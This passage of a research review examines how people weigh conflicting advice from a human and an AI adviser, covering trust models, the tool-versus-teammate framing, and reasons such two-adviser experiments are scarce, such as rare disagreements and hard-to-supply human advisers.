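However, people do seem to judge machines' motives. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which delivery drivers saw AI managers as less benevolent than human ones. Lower perceived benevolence predicted lower trust even after the researchers controlled for ability and integrity. Leaving benevolence out of a questionnaire about a machine could therefore hide part of why people reject its advice.

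These theories list reasons for trust but do not explain how a person compares two advisers. To predict a choice, researchers would at least need to ask the same questions about both advisers, which the convoy researchers did not do.

### A trust model for two advisers

Marchand and colleagues adapted a model of trust in automation to situations with two advisers. The original model, from Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review of 127 studies, divides trust into three kinds. Dispositional trust depends on characteristics of the person such as personality, age and culture, situational trust on circumstances such as risk, and learned trust on what the person knows about the particular system.

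In the adapted model, the decision-maker has separate learned trust in the human and the machine, but only a single level each of dispositional and situational trust. Marchand and colleagues reasoned that reliability matters for both advisers, while the other grounds for trust differ between them. They therefore predicted that people would choose the adviser with the higher reliability figure, as the pilots mostly did.

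If the shared parts of the model simply add to learned trust, they cannot explain which adviser people choose, because they raise trust in both equally. Yet Marchand and colleagues expected age and experience, which belong to dispositional trust, to move people towards the AI. That would require separate dispositions towards humans and machines, or one disposition that affects trust in the two differently. The same applies to risk. The model would make clearer predictions if it included these separate effects.

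The model also covers only the first interaction, so it cannot describe how preferences changed during the X-ray task. It omits the decision-maker's own opinion, which hardly mattered for the French pilots, who had little information besides the advice, but would matter a great deal for a screening panel.

### Trust in the parts or in the whole

Research on equipment with several automated parts distinguishes two ways a fault in one part can affect trust. With component-specific trust, the fault lowers trust in that part only. With system-wide trust, it also lowers trust in the other parts, though usually by less.

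Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, trace research on component-specific trust from the early 1990s. People running a simulated pasteurisation plant kept their trust in its parts separate. In later studies with aircraft gauges and drones, one bad component lowered trust in the good ones. Giving four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes did not prevent this.

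In Lopez and colleagues' own experiment, 82 students used a simulated smart-home app to set the lights in four rooms. The automation always worked at first, then became only 60% reliable in one room. When a single voice assistant controlled all four rooms, trust changed for every room. When each room had its own assistant, trust fell only for the faulty one. In both setups, students used the automation less only in the faulty room, so with a single assistant, trust changed more widely than reliance did.

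None of the components in these studies was a person. Since a person and a machine differ more than two synthetic voices do, we might expect mostly component-specific trust when they conflict. But similarity may not be the cause of system-wide trust, since Ross found no significant spillover between robots of the same type. System-wide trust seems more likely if the decision-maker thinks of the person and the machine as one source, as a patient might when a doctor reads out an AI's opinion.

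Both patterns also start from a known fault, but when advisers conflict and there is no feedback, the decision-maker learns only that at least one of them is wrong. She may then trust both a little less because she doesn't know which to blame. In the data this would look like system-wide trust, even though she sees the two advisers as entirely separate.

### The machine as a tool or a teammate

Matthews and five co-authors published a newer theory of human–AI conflict and compromise on 20 July 2026. It starts from how a person thinks of the AI. Someone who sees it as a tool treats a disagreement as a technical matter and tries to settle it by examining the evidence and the method. Someone who sees it as a teammate is more likely to look for a story that explains the disagreement, and may conclude that the AI is being obstructive or wants to take over her role. A compromise then requires her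 to trust the AI's intentions as well as its competence.

Matthews and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of reasoning with a suspicious email and a parole hearing. A person or a program can combine an email's features, such as spelling mistakes or a false sender address, into a probability of fraud. A parole board imagines how a prisoner's life might go after release. Two people with different stories about the prisoner cannot resolve their disagreement by averaging the stories.

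For technical disagreements, the theory uses psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. The model represents a judgement as a weighted sum of cues and compares the weights a person uses with how well each cue predicts the outcome. In 1965, Hammond applied the model to disagreements between people, as Dhami and Olsson (2008) describe in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*.

The model can show why two advisers with the same facts disagree. Suppose an officer and an AI rate the danger of a route from 0 to 10 using two cues. Past bombings score 8 on this route and informants' reports score 2. The officer gives bombings a weight of 0.3 and reports 0.7, so he rates the danger at 3.8. The AI's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so its rating is 6.8. Matthews and colleagues suggest averaging the weights as one form of compromise. This gives 5.3, the same as averaging the two ratings. The main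 benefit of knowing the weights is that the decision-maker can find out which cue has predicted attacks better and move towards the adviser who relies on it more.

People seem to handle such cues fairly well. In one of the group's experiments, participants used what they could see and messages from a human or AI partner to judge whether a person was a threat. They combined the cues more or less rationally, but gave some of the partner's cues, including signs of aggression, less weight than cues they could see themselves.

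Less evidence supports the theory's account of teammates. In another experiment by the group, a robot disagreed with participants about most of the possible threats in a simulated city. The researchers expected people to trust the robot more, and compromise more, if it could discuss its reasons or think aloud. Both features worked less well than a single explanatory message or a statement of good intent. Matthews and colleagues suggest that talking made the robot seem like an obstructive teammate. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and they could have used the same theory to explain the opposite result by saying that talking made the robot seem like a good teammate. A proper test would measure how participants think of the robot before the conflict begins. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need measures that distinguish the two views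 more clearly.

The theory also describes a person who disagrees with one adviser, rather than one who must choose between two. Adding a human adviser could make rank more important. In an air traffic control simulation that Matthews and colleagues cite, people accepted artificial agents' recommendations more readily when the agents seemed more human and had a lower rank. People might therefore be less receptive to an AI that appears to overrule a senior officer than to one that presents itself as the officer's assistant.

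### The frameworks applied to one convoy

The convoy conflict that Pearson and colleagues used could distinguish between several of these accounts if participants gave numerical estimates as well as choosing a route. Suppose a participant puts the chance of an attack on the northern road at 40%, the officer puts it at 20% and an AI's estimate is 70%, and both advisers have equally good records. A participant who weights all three figures equally will reach a final estimate of about 43%. One who ignores the advice furthest from their own estimate and averages the other two figures will reach 30%. One who favours the officer, giving a weight of 0.5 to the officer's estimate, 0.3 to their own and 0.2 to the AI's, will reach 36%.

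Researchers could then swap the two recommendations for other participants.

| How the participant decides | Officer says 20%, AI says 70% | Officer says 70%, AI says 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Weights all three equally | 43% | 43% |
| Ignores the most distant advice | 30% | 30% |
| Favours the officer | 36% | 51% |

Swapping the advice between the two advisers matters only if people prefer one of them. However, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people update their beliefs on AI advice, warns that a human adviser selected to give an AI's recommendations is not a typical human adviser. People may notice something odd about him. It would be sensible to include some genuine advice from each source as well, to check that people treat it the same way as the swapped advice.

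To test Marchand and colleagues' model, researchers could pay participants more for a safe arrival while keeping the map and both recommendations the same. If the shared kinds of trust cancel out, higher stakes will not change how participants choose between the officer and the AI. If participants move towards the AI, as Lyons and Stokes's results suggest they might, the model would need a separate effect of risk on each adviser.

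Researchers could distinguish component-specific from system-wide trust by revealing that the AI was wrong about an earlier route and measuring trust in both advisers before and after. The weights alone could mislead them, because each adviser's weight also depends on how much the participant trusts the other. Suppose a participant first considers the AI as precise as herself and the officer twice as precise, so the officer's weight is 2/4 = 0.5. After the error is revealed, her estimate of the AI's precision falls from 1 to 0.2 and of the officer's from 2 to 1.8, while her own stays at 1. The officer's weight rises to 1.8/3 = 0.6 although she trusts him less. The ratio of his weight to her own falls from 2 to 1.8, which correctly reflects the loss of trust.

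Testing the tool and teammate theory requires a different comparison. Researchers could show some participants a list of the cues the AI used and their weights, and have others discuss the same information with the AI. The theory predicts that the list will help most among people who already think of the AI as a tool. For people who think of it as a teammate, the effect of a discussion should depend on whether they believe the AI is on their side. Researchers would therefore have to ask about both beliefs before the conflict.

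## Why there are so few studies

To test any of these theories, researchers need a human adviser, a machine adviser and a decision on which the two disagree. Few have put all three into one experiment. Marchand and colleagues cite six earlier studies with two aids, or about one every four years. One is a 1997 book chapter by Lerch, Prietula and Kulik on trust in advice from expert systems, which are programs meant to imitate a specialist's reasoning. Of the other five, three used a convoy task, one used X-ray screening and one concerned financial advice.

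The true number of studies is at most five. The financial study, *Who do you choose?* (Zhang, Pentina and Fan, 2021), randomly assigned each respondent to an expert human adviser, a novice human adviser or a robo-adviser (an automated investment service). No respondent heard from both a person and a machine, so none had to choose between them.

The list is also incomplete, because Marchand and colleagues were introducing an experiment, not surveying the field. It leaves out Önkal and colleagues' second forecasting study from 2009. Five more papers have appeared since 2023: the mine-detection experiment with a co-commander, Chaudron and colleagues' experiment with a map program, Lu and colleagues' film reviews, Pal and colleagues' investors, and Marchand and colleagues' own pilots. That makes about eleven papers. A thorough search would find others, but eleven is very few for a field where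 a single review can cover more than a hundred experiments.

### What the reviews counted

Most of those reviews are about human–AI teaming, in which people and machines work towards a shared goal. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) gives the most detail on who was in each team. It classifies 54 experiments from 53 papers, and in 34 of the experiments the team was one human and one AI. Its table lists only 15 experiments with a second human in at least some of the teams.

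Hughes and Habli found no experiment in which humans and AI "intentionally held opposing views", partly because of how they defined their categories. They were looking for negotiation, where parties in conflict try to settle their differences, and they counted joint work towards a common goal as problem-solving. Under those definitions, the French pilots were solving a problem with two advisers. Some of the 15 experiments probably did involve conflict. In one, three or four people each guessed the answer to a quiz question and then tried to reach a consensus with an AI. The AI must sometimes have agreed with one teammate and disagreed with another, but a survey of team types would not record that.

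In 11 of the 15, the people and the AI also had different jobs. For example, an AI navigated a reconnaissance aircraft while one person flew it and another took the photographs. Adding a second human to such a team doesn't produce conflicting advice, because each member is answering a different question.

The survey's search was also narrow. Hughes and Habli looked for papers in English with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. The survey's 53 papers include none of the six studies that Marchand and colleagues cite, and Marchand and colleagues' own paper is in French.

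Four other reviews have their own limits: *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Schelble, Barron and colleagues, 2020); a review by Chung, Holder and colleagues of the simulated tasks that researchers use; *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025); and *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026).

| Review | Size | What it left out | What it shows about second humans or conflict |
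|---|---|---|---|
| Schelble and colleagues | 76 articles | Machines without a distinct role and some agency | Team composition is among the main variables |
| Chung and colleagues | 68 studies | Work other than human–agent teaming | A significant portion had one human and one agent |
| Wang and colleagues | 133 papers | People merely using an AI-supported tool | Deliberately includes pairs of one human and one agent |
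| Kargarnovin and colleagues | 104 studies | Work before 2015 and preprints | None of its nine topics is conflict between advisers |
| Hughes and Habli | 54 experiments | Papers without "human-AI team" in the title or keywords | 15 had a second human |

We can't add these figures together, because the reviews overlap, and we can't work out what share of experiments involved conflicting advice. Kargarnovin and colleagues gave each study one main topic, most often performance (24 studies) or trust (15). They would have put an experiment like the pilots' under trust or decision-making, so the totals wouldn't show that it involved conflicting advice. The exclusions may also have left out some of these experiments, because a machine adviser only recommends an answer and so may not qualify as a teammate.

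A better sign of neglect is that the topic is missing from an expert list of research needs. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) sets out nine research objectives in its chapter on how people and AI systems interact, covering matters such as sharing tasks and handing over control. None concerns a person who gets conflicting advice from a colleague and a machine. The nearest is about managing several AI systems at once.

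### One operator and one machine

The best-documented explanation is that researchers first developed the theory for one person advised by one machine. Marchand and colleagues point out that Hoff and Bashir designed their trust model for a single adviser, the situation that automation bias researchers had traditionally studied. The usual definition of automation bias doesn't include a second adviser either.

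Researchers did sometimes add another person. Marchand and colleagues cite a 2000 paper by Skitka and colleagues that, judging by its title, is about whether crews avoid automation bias better than individuals. But crew members share the decision. A study would reproduce the investor's problem only if the second person made a recommendation and left the choice to the participant.

The older questions had little to do with another human's opinion. Much of the National Academies' chapter, for example, is about levels of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does, and about whether a person who has been watching a machine can take over when it fails.

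Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* that a pilot treats even a sophisticated autopilot as part of the aircraft's controls, and sets a heading much as someone picks a floor in a lift. This view of machines may explain why researchers rarely studied whether people trust a machine more than a colleague.

As machines became more independent, researchers began to study them as teammates, but often by having a program take over a human's job. In a drone simulation that Lyons and colleagues describe, a program filled one of three crew positions. Its team did as well as three human novices but worse than a team that included an expert. The result shows whether a program can do the job, but not whom one human crew member would believe if the program contradicted the other. Lyons and colleagues also found a related gap, a "dearth of literature" on dividing tasks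 in teams with several members.

This history explains why researchers started with one adviser better than it explains why so few went on to study advisers who conflict. Psychologists had a method for studying people with several advisers by 1995, and the Überlingen collision made the conflict between machine and human advice widely known in 2002. In aviation, the rule that gave TCAS priority from 2003 may have made the question look settled. That is a guess, and it would not apply to medicine or finance, which have no such rule.

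### Comparing labels instead

Another likely reason is that a simpler experiment, the label study, seemed to answer the question. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues ran one with a simulated medical X-ray task. They told each participant that their support came from an AI, an expert or a novice.

Such an experiment has advantages. The researchers don't need to produce disagreements, and they can ask directly which kind of adviser people trust more, as Rieger and colleagues do in their subtitle.

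The answers also seem to apply to conflicts. Zhang and colleagues found that consumers preferred expert human advisers to robo-advisers, but found no significant difference between robo-advisers and novice humans in how well people expected them to perform or how willing people were to hire them. A reader might naturally conclude that the investor will side with an experienced human adviser against her app, and that she could go either way if the adviser is new to the job.

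Researchers are unlikely to write that they avoided a two-adviser experiment because a label study was good enough, so this explanation has to be inferred. One piece of evidence is that Marchand and colleagues, who specialize in the two-adviser design, still counted Zhang and colleagues' study as a two-adviser study in the list of six. If they could overlook the difference between the designs, other researchers may well have thought it unimportant.

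Whether people consider one source or two can affect how they respond to advice. In Önkal and colleagues' second study, the expert label made a large difference only when the other forecast was statistical. But the 2019 experiments that found people more receptive to an algorithm's advice found this whether people considered the two sources together or separately. The preference weakened when the alternative was a person's own estimate. A label study may therefore predict the outcome of a conflict quite well in some tasks and badly in others, and researchers can only find out which by running both kinds of study.

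### Good advisers seldom disagree

Even a researcher who wants to study conflicts may have trouble getting enough of them. Suppose two advisers answer yes/no questions, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If each is 80% accurate, they will disagree on 32% of questions, but if each is 95% accurate, they will disagree on only 9.5%.

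Correlated errors make conflicts even rarer. If r is the correlation between the advisers' errors, the share of conflicts becomes 2p(1 − p)(1 − r). The table uses r = 0.4, close to the correlation Shi and colleagues measured between people and AI models. It also gives the average number of questions a participant would have to answer to encounter 20 conflicts.

| Accuracy of each adviser | Conflicts, independent errors | Questions needed | Conflicts, correlation of 0.4 | Questions needed |
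|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 63 | 19% | 104 |
| 95% | 9.5% | 211 | 5.7% | 351 |
| 99% | 2.0% | 1,010 | 1.2% | 1,684 |

Twenty conflicts is not many, since each adviser will be right in only about ten of them. With two 95% accurate advisers, even the smaller figure of 211 questions would take almost an hour at 15 seconds each, and on nine questions out of ten the participant would learn only that her advisers agree. She might reasonably stop paying attention before the conflicts came up.

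The difficulty applies mainly when both advisers are good. If the machine is 99% accurate and the human 80%, they will disagree on about 21% of questions, which gives researchers enough conflicts to study. But the machine will be right in 96% of those conflicts, so a participant who always follows it will almost always be right. Researchers could still study whether people follow the machine as often as they should, but they would have few cases for testing whether people can tell when it is wrong.

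Most experimenters avoid this problem by creating artificial conflicts, as Marchand and colleagues did with their paired images. This saved a lot of time but left them without a right answer.

It may also have made the reliability figures hard to believe. Two advisers who are each right 90% of the time and err independently can disagree in at most 19% of cases, because both are right in the other 81%. Each pilot saw that combination four times, and the advisers disagreed every time. The chance of that is less than one in 750. A pilot who noticed might have concluded that the figures were invented, or that he was seeing only disputed cases. In those cases, two equally reliable advisers are equally likely to be right, but he cannot work out from the 90% figures how often either is right.

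Researchers can include more decisions on which the machine and the human agree. In their study of pedigree, Pearson and colleagues gave participants conflicting advice on only two of the eight route decisions. This is more believable, but it yields only two useful choices per person, so the researchers needed 200 people to collect 400 such choices.

### More conditions, and a human who has to be found

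A second adviser also multiplies the number of versions an experiment needs. Marchand and colleagues used four reliability levels for each adviser, which made 16 combinations, where a single adviser would have needed only four. Describing each adviser as a novice or an expert would have raised the total to 64, and varying which adviser spoke first would have raised it to 128. At four trials per combination, each pilot would have had to make 512 decisions.

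Researchers rarely test every combination of features. They fix some and vary others, which is sensible but makes it hard to compare experiments that fix different features. The convoy experiments and the pilots' experiment differ in the task, the machine, the participants and what people knew about each adviser's record, so their different results have many possible explanations.

A human adviser is often harder to provide than an AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* illustrates why. In this experiment by Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 377 people looked at photographs of faces, estimated the chance that the person pictured was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their estimate. This produced more than 60,000 pairs of estimates. The researchers could have used a human novice or expert as the adviser. They chose an AI partly because they could check its recommendations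 on a large number of photographs, and because the way it produced them stayed the same. A person would get tired, might improve with practice, and could not judge nearly as many faces.

Some researchers therefore use a substitute, such as the co-commander with his programmed recommendations or the chatbot that played Dr. Alex.

A substitute also causes a problem when researchers want to separate the source of the advice from its content. The obvious method is to tell half of the participants that the machine's answers came from a person. That person would be untypical, which is the problem Kovach and colleagues warn about. If a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time with independent errors, they give the same answer to a yes/no question 68% of the time. The chance that they match on 20 questions in a row is 0.68 to the 20th power, or about one in 2,200.

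Participants may notice that something is wrong with a supposed human colleague who makes the same mistakes as an AI. If the AI takes a middle-aged man for a teenager because the photograph is badly lit, a participant may blame a quirk in the software, but if the colleague does the same, she may doubt his competence or suspect that he does not exist. She would then rely on him less because his advice seemed unnatural, and the experimenter could mistake this for a preference for machines.

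Researchers also compromise when they choose a setting. Kim and colleagues chose academic advising partly because its moderate stakes let them study trust without complications that might arise in medicine or finance. That is reasonable, but medicine and finance are where people most need to know what to do about conflicting advice. In Kargarnovin and colleagues' review, gaming and entertainment account for 19% of the studies and healthcare for 9%.

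These obstacles probably do more to explain why the existing experiments are small and artificial than why there are so few. Marchand and colleagues needed only 74 participants, and Lu and colleagues recruited hundreds of people online. Five of the eleven papers date from 2023 or later, even though machines have become more accurate and the practical problems remain, so researchers' interest seems to matter more. But the increase may only reflect the growth of research on people and AI generally. Hughes and Habli found that most of their 54 experiments had appeared in the previous two years.

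### The same question under other names

The strongest objection to this account is that researchers do study the subject, but in several fields and under different names. Radiologists write about "arbitration", advice researchers about "second opinions" or "multiple advisers", and psychologists who study children about "conflicting testimony". A search for studies of automation bias with two decision aids will miss most of this work.

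There is good evidence that the research is scattered. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe work on human–AI teaming as dispersed across domains, constructs and research traditions, and Wang and colleagues call it fragmented. Marchand and colleagues' bibliography includes no work on breast screening, and it leaves out Önkal and colleagues' forecasting experiments, which had compared a human source with a statistical one 15 years earlier.

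Breast screening also produces enough conflicts to study, because so many women attend. The disagreements in the Stockholm trial were real, and so were both advisers. But researchers may have to wait years to learn which adviser was right about the women the panel cleared.

The experiments with children come closer to the investor's position than most studies of adults do. In a typical design, a child watches two informants name familiar objects, and one of them makes mistakes. The informants then give different names to an object the child has never seen, and the child decides which name to accept. When one informant is a person and the other a robot, the child gets conflicting advice from a human and a machine. The child usually has no answer of her own, and the researchers control each informant's record. They can make the robot accurate and the person inaccurate for some children and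 do the reverse for others, which separates the effect of the record from the effect of the source.

Experiments in which children choose between a person's and a robot's name for an object fill part of the gap. They can show whether a preference for human informants is present early in life and how much evidence of error it takes to overcome it. But the name of an object is a convention among people, so a child who believes the person may be relying on the better authority on words. Whether a scan shows a tumour doesn't depend on convention. Children in these experiments also have little to lose, no professional duty and no colleague to face afterwards.

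Collecting the scattered work therefore makes the subject look larger, but it yields few experiments that show whether adults choose well. To show that, researchers need to observe the choice and know the right answer. Of the eleven papers, Lu and colleagues' study of film reviews and Merritt and colleagues' study of an X-ray task come closest, although the human adviser was a stranger in the first and was only presented as a person in the second.
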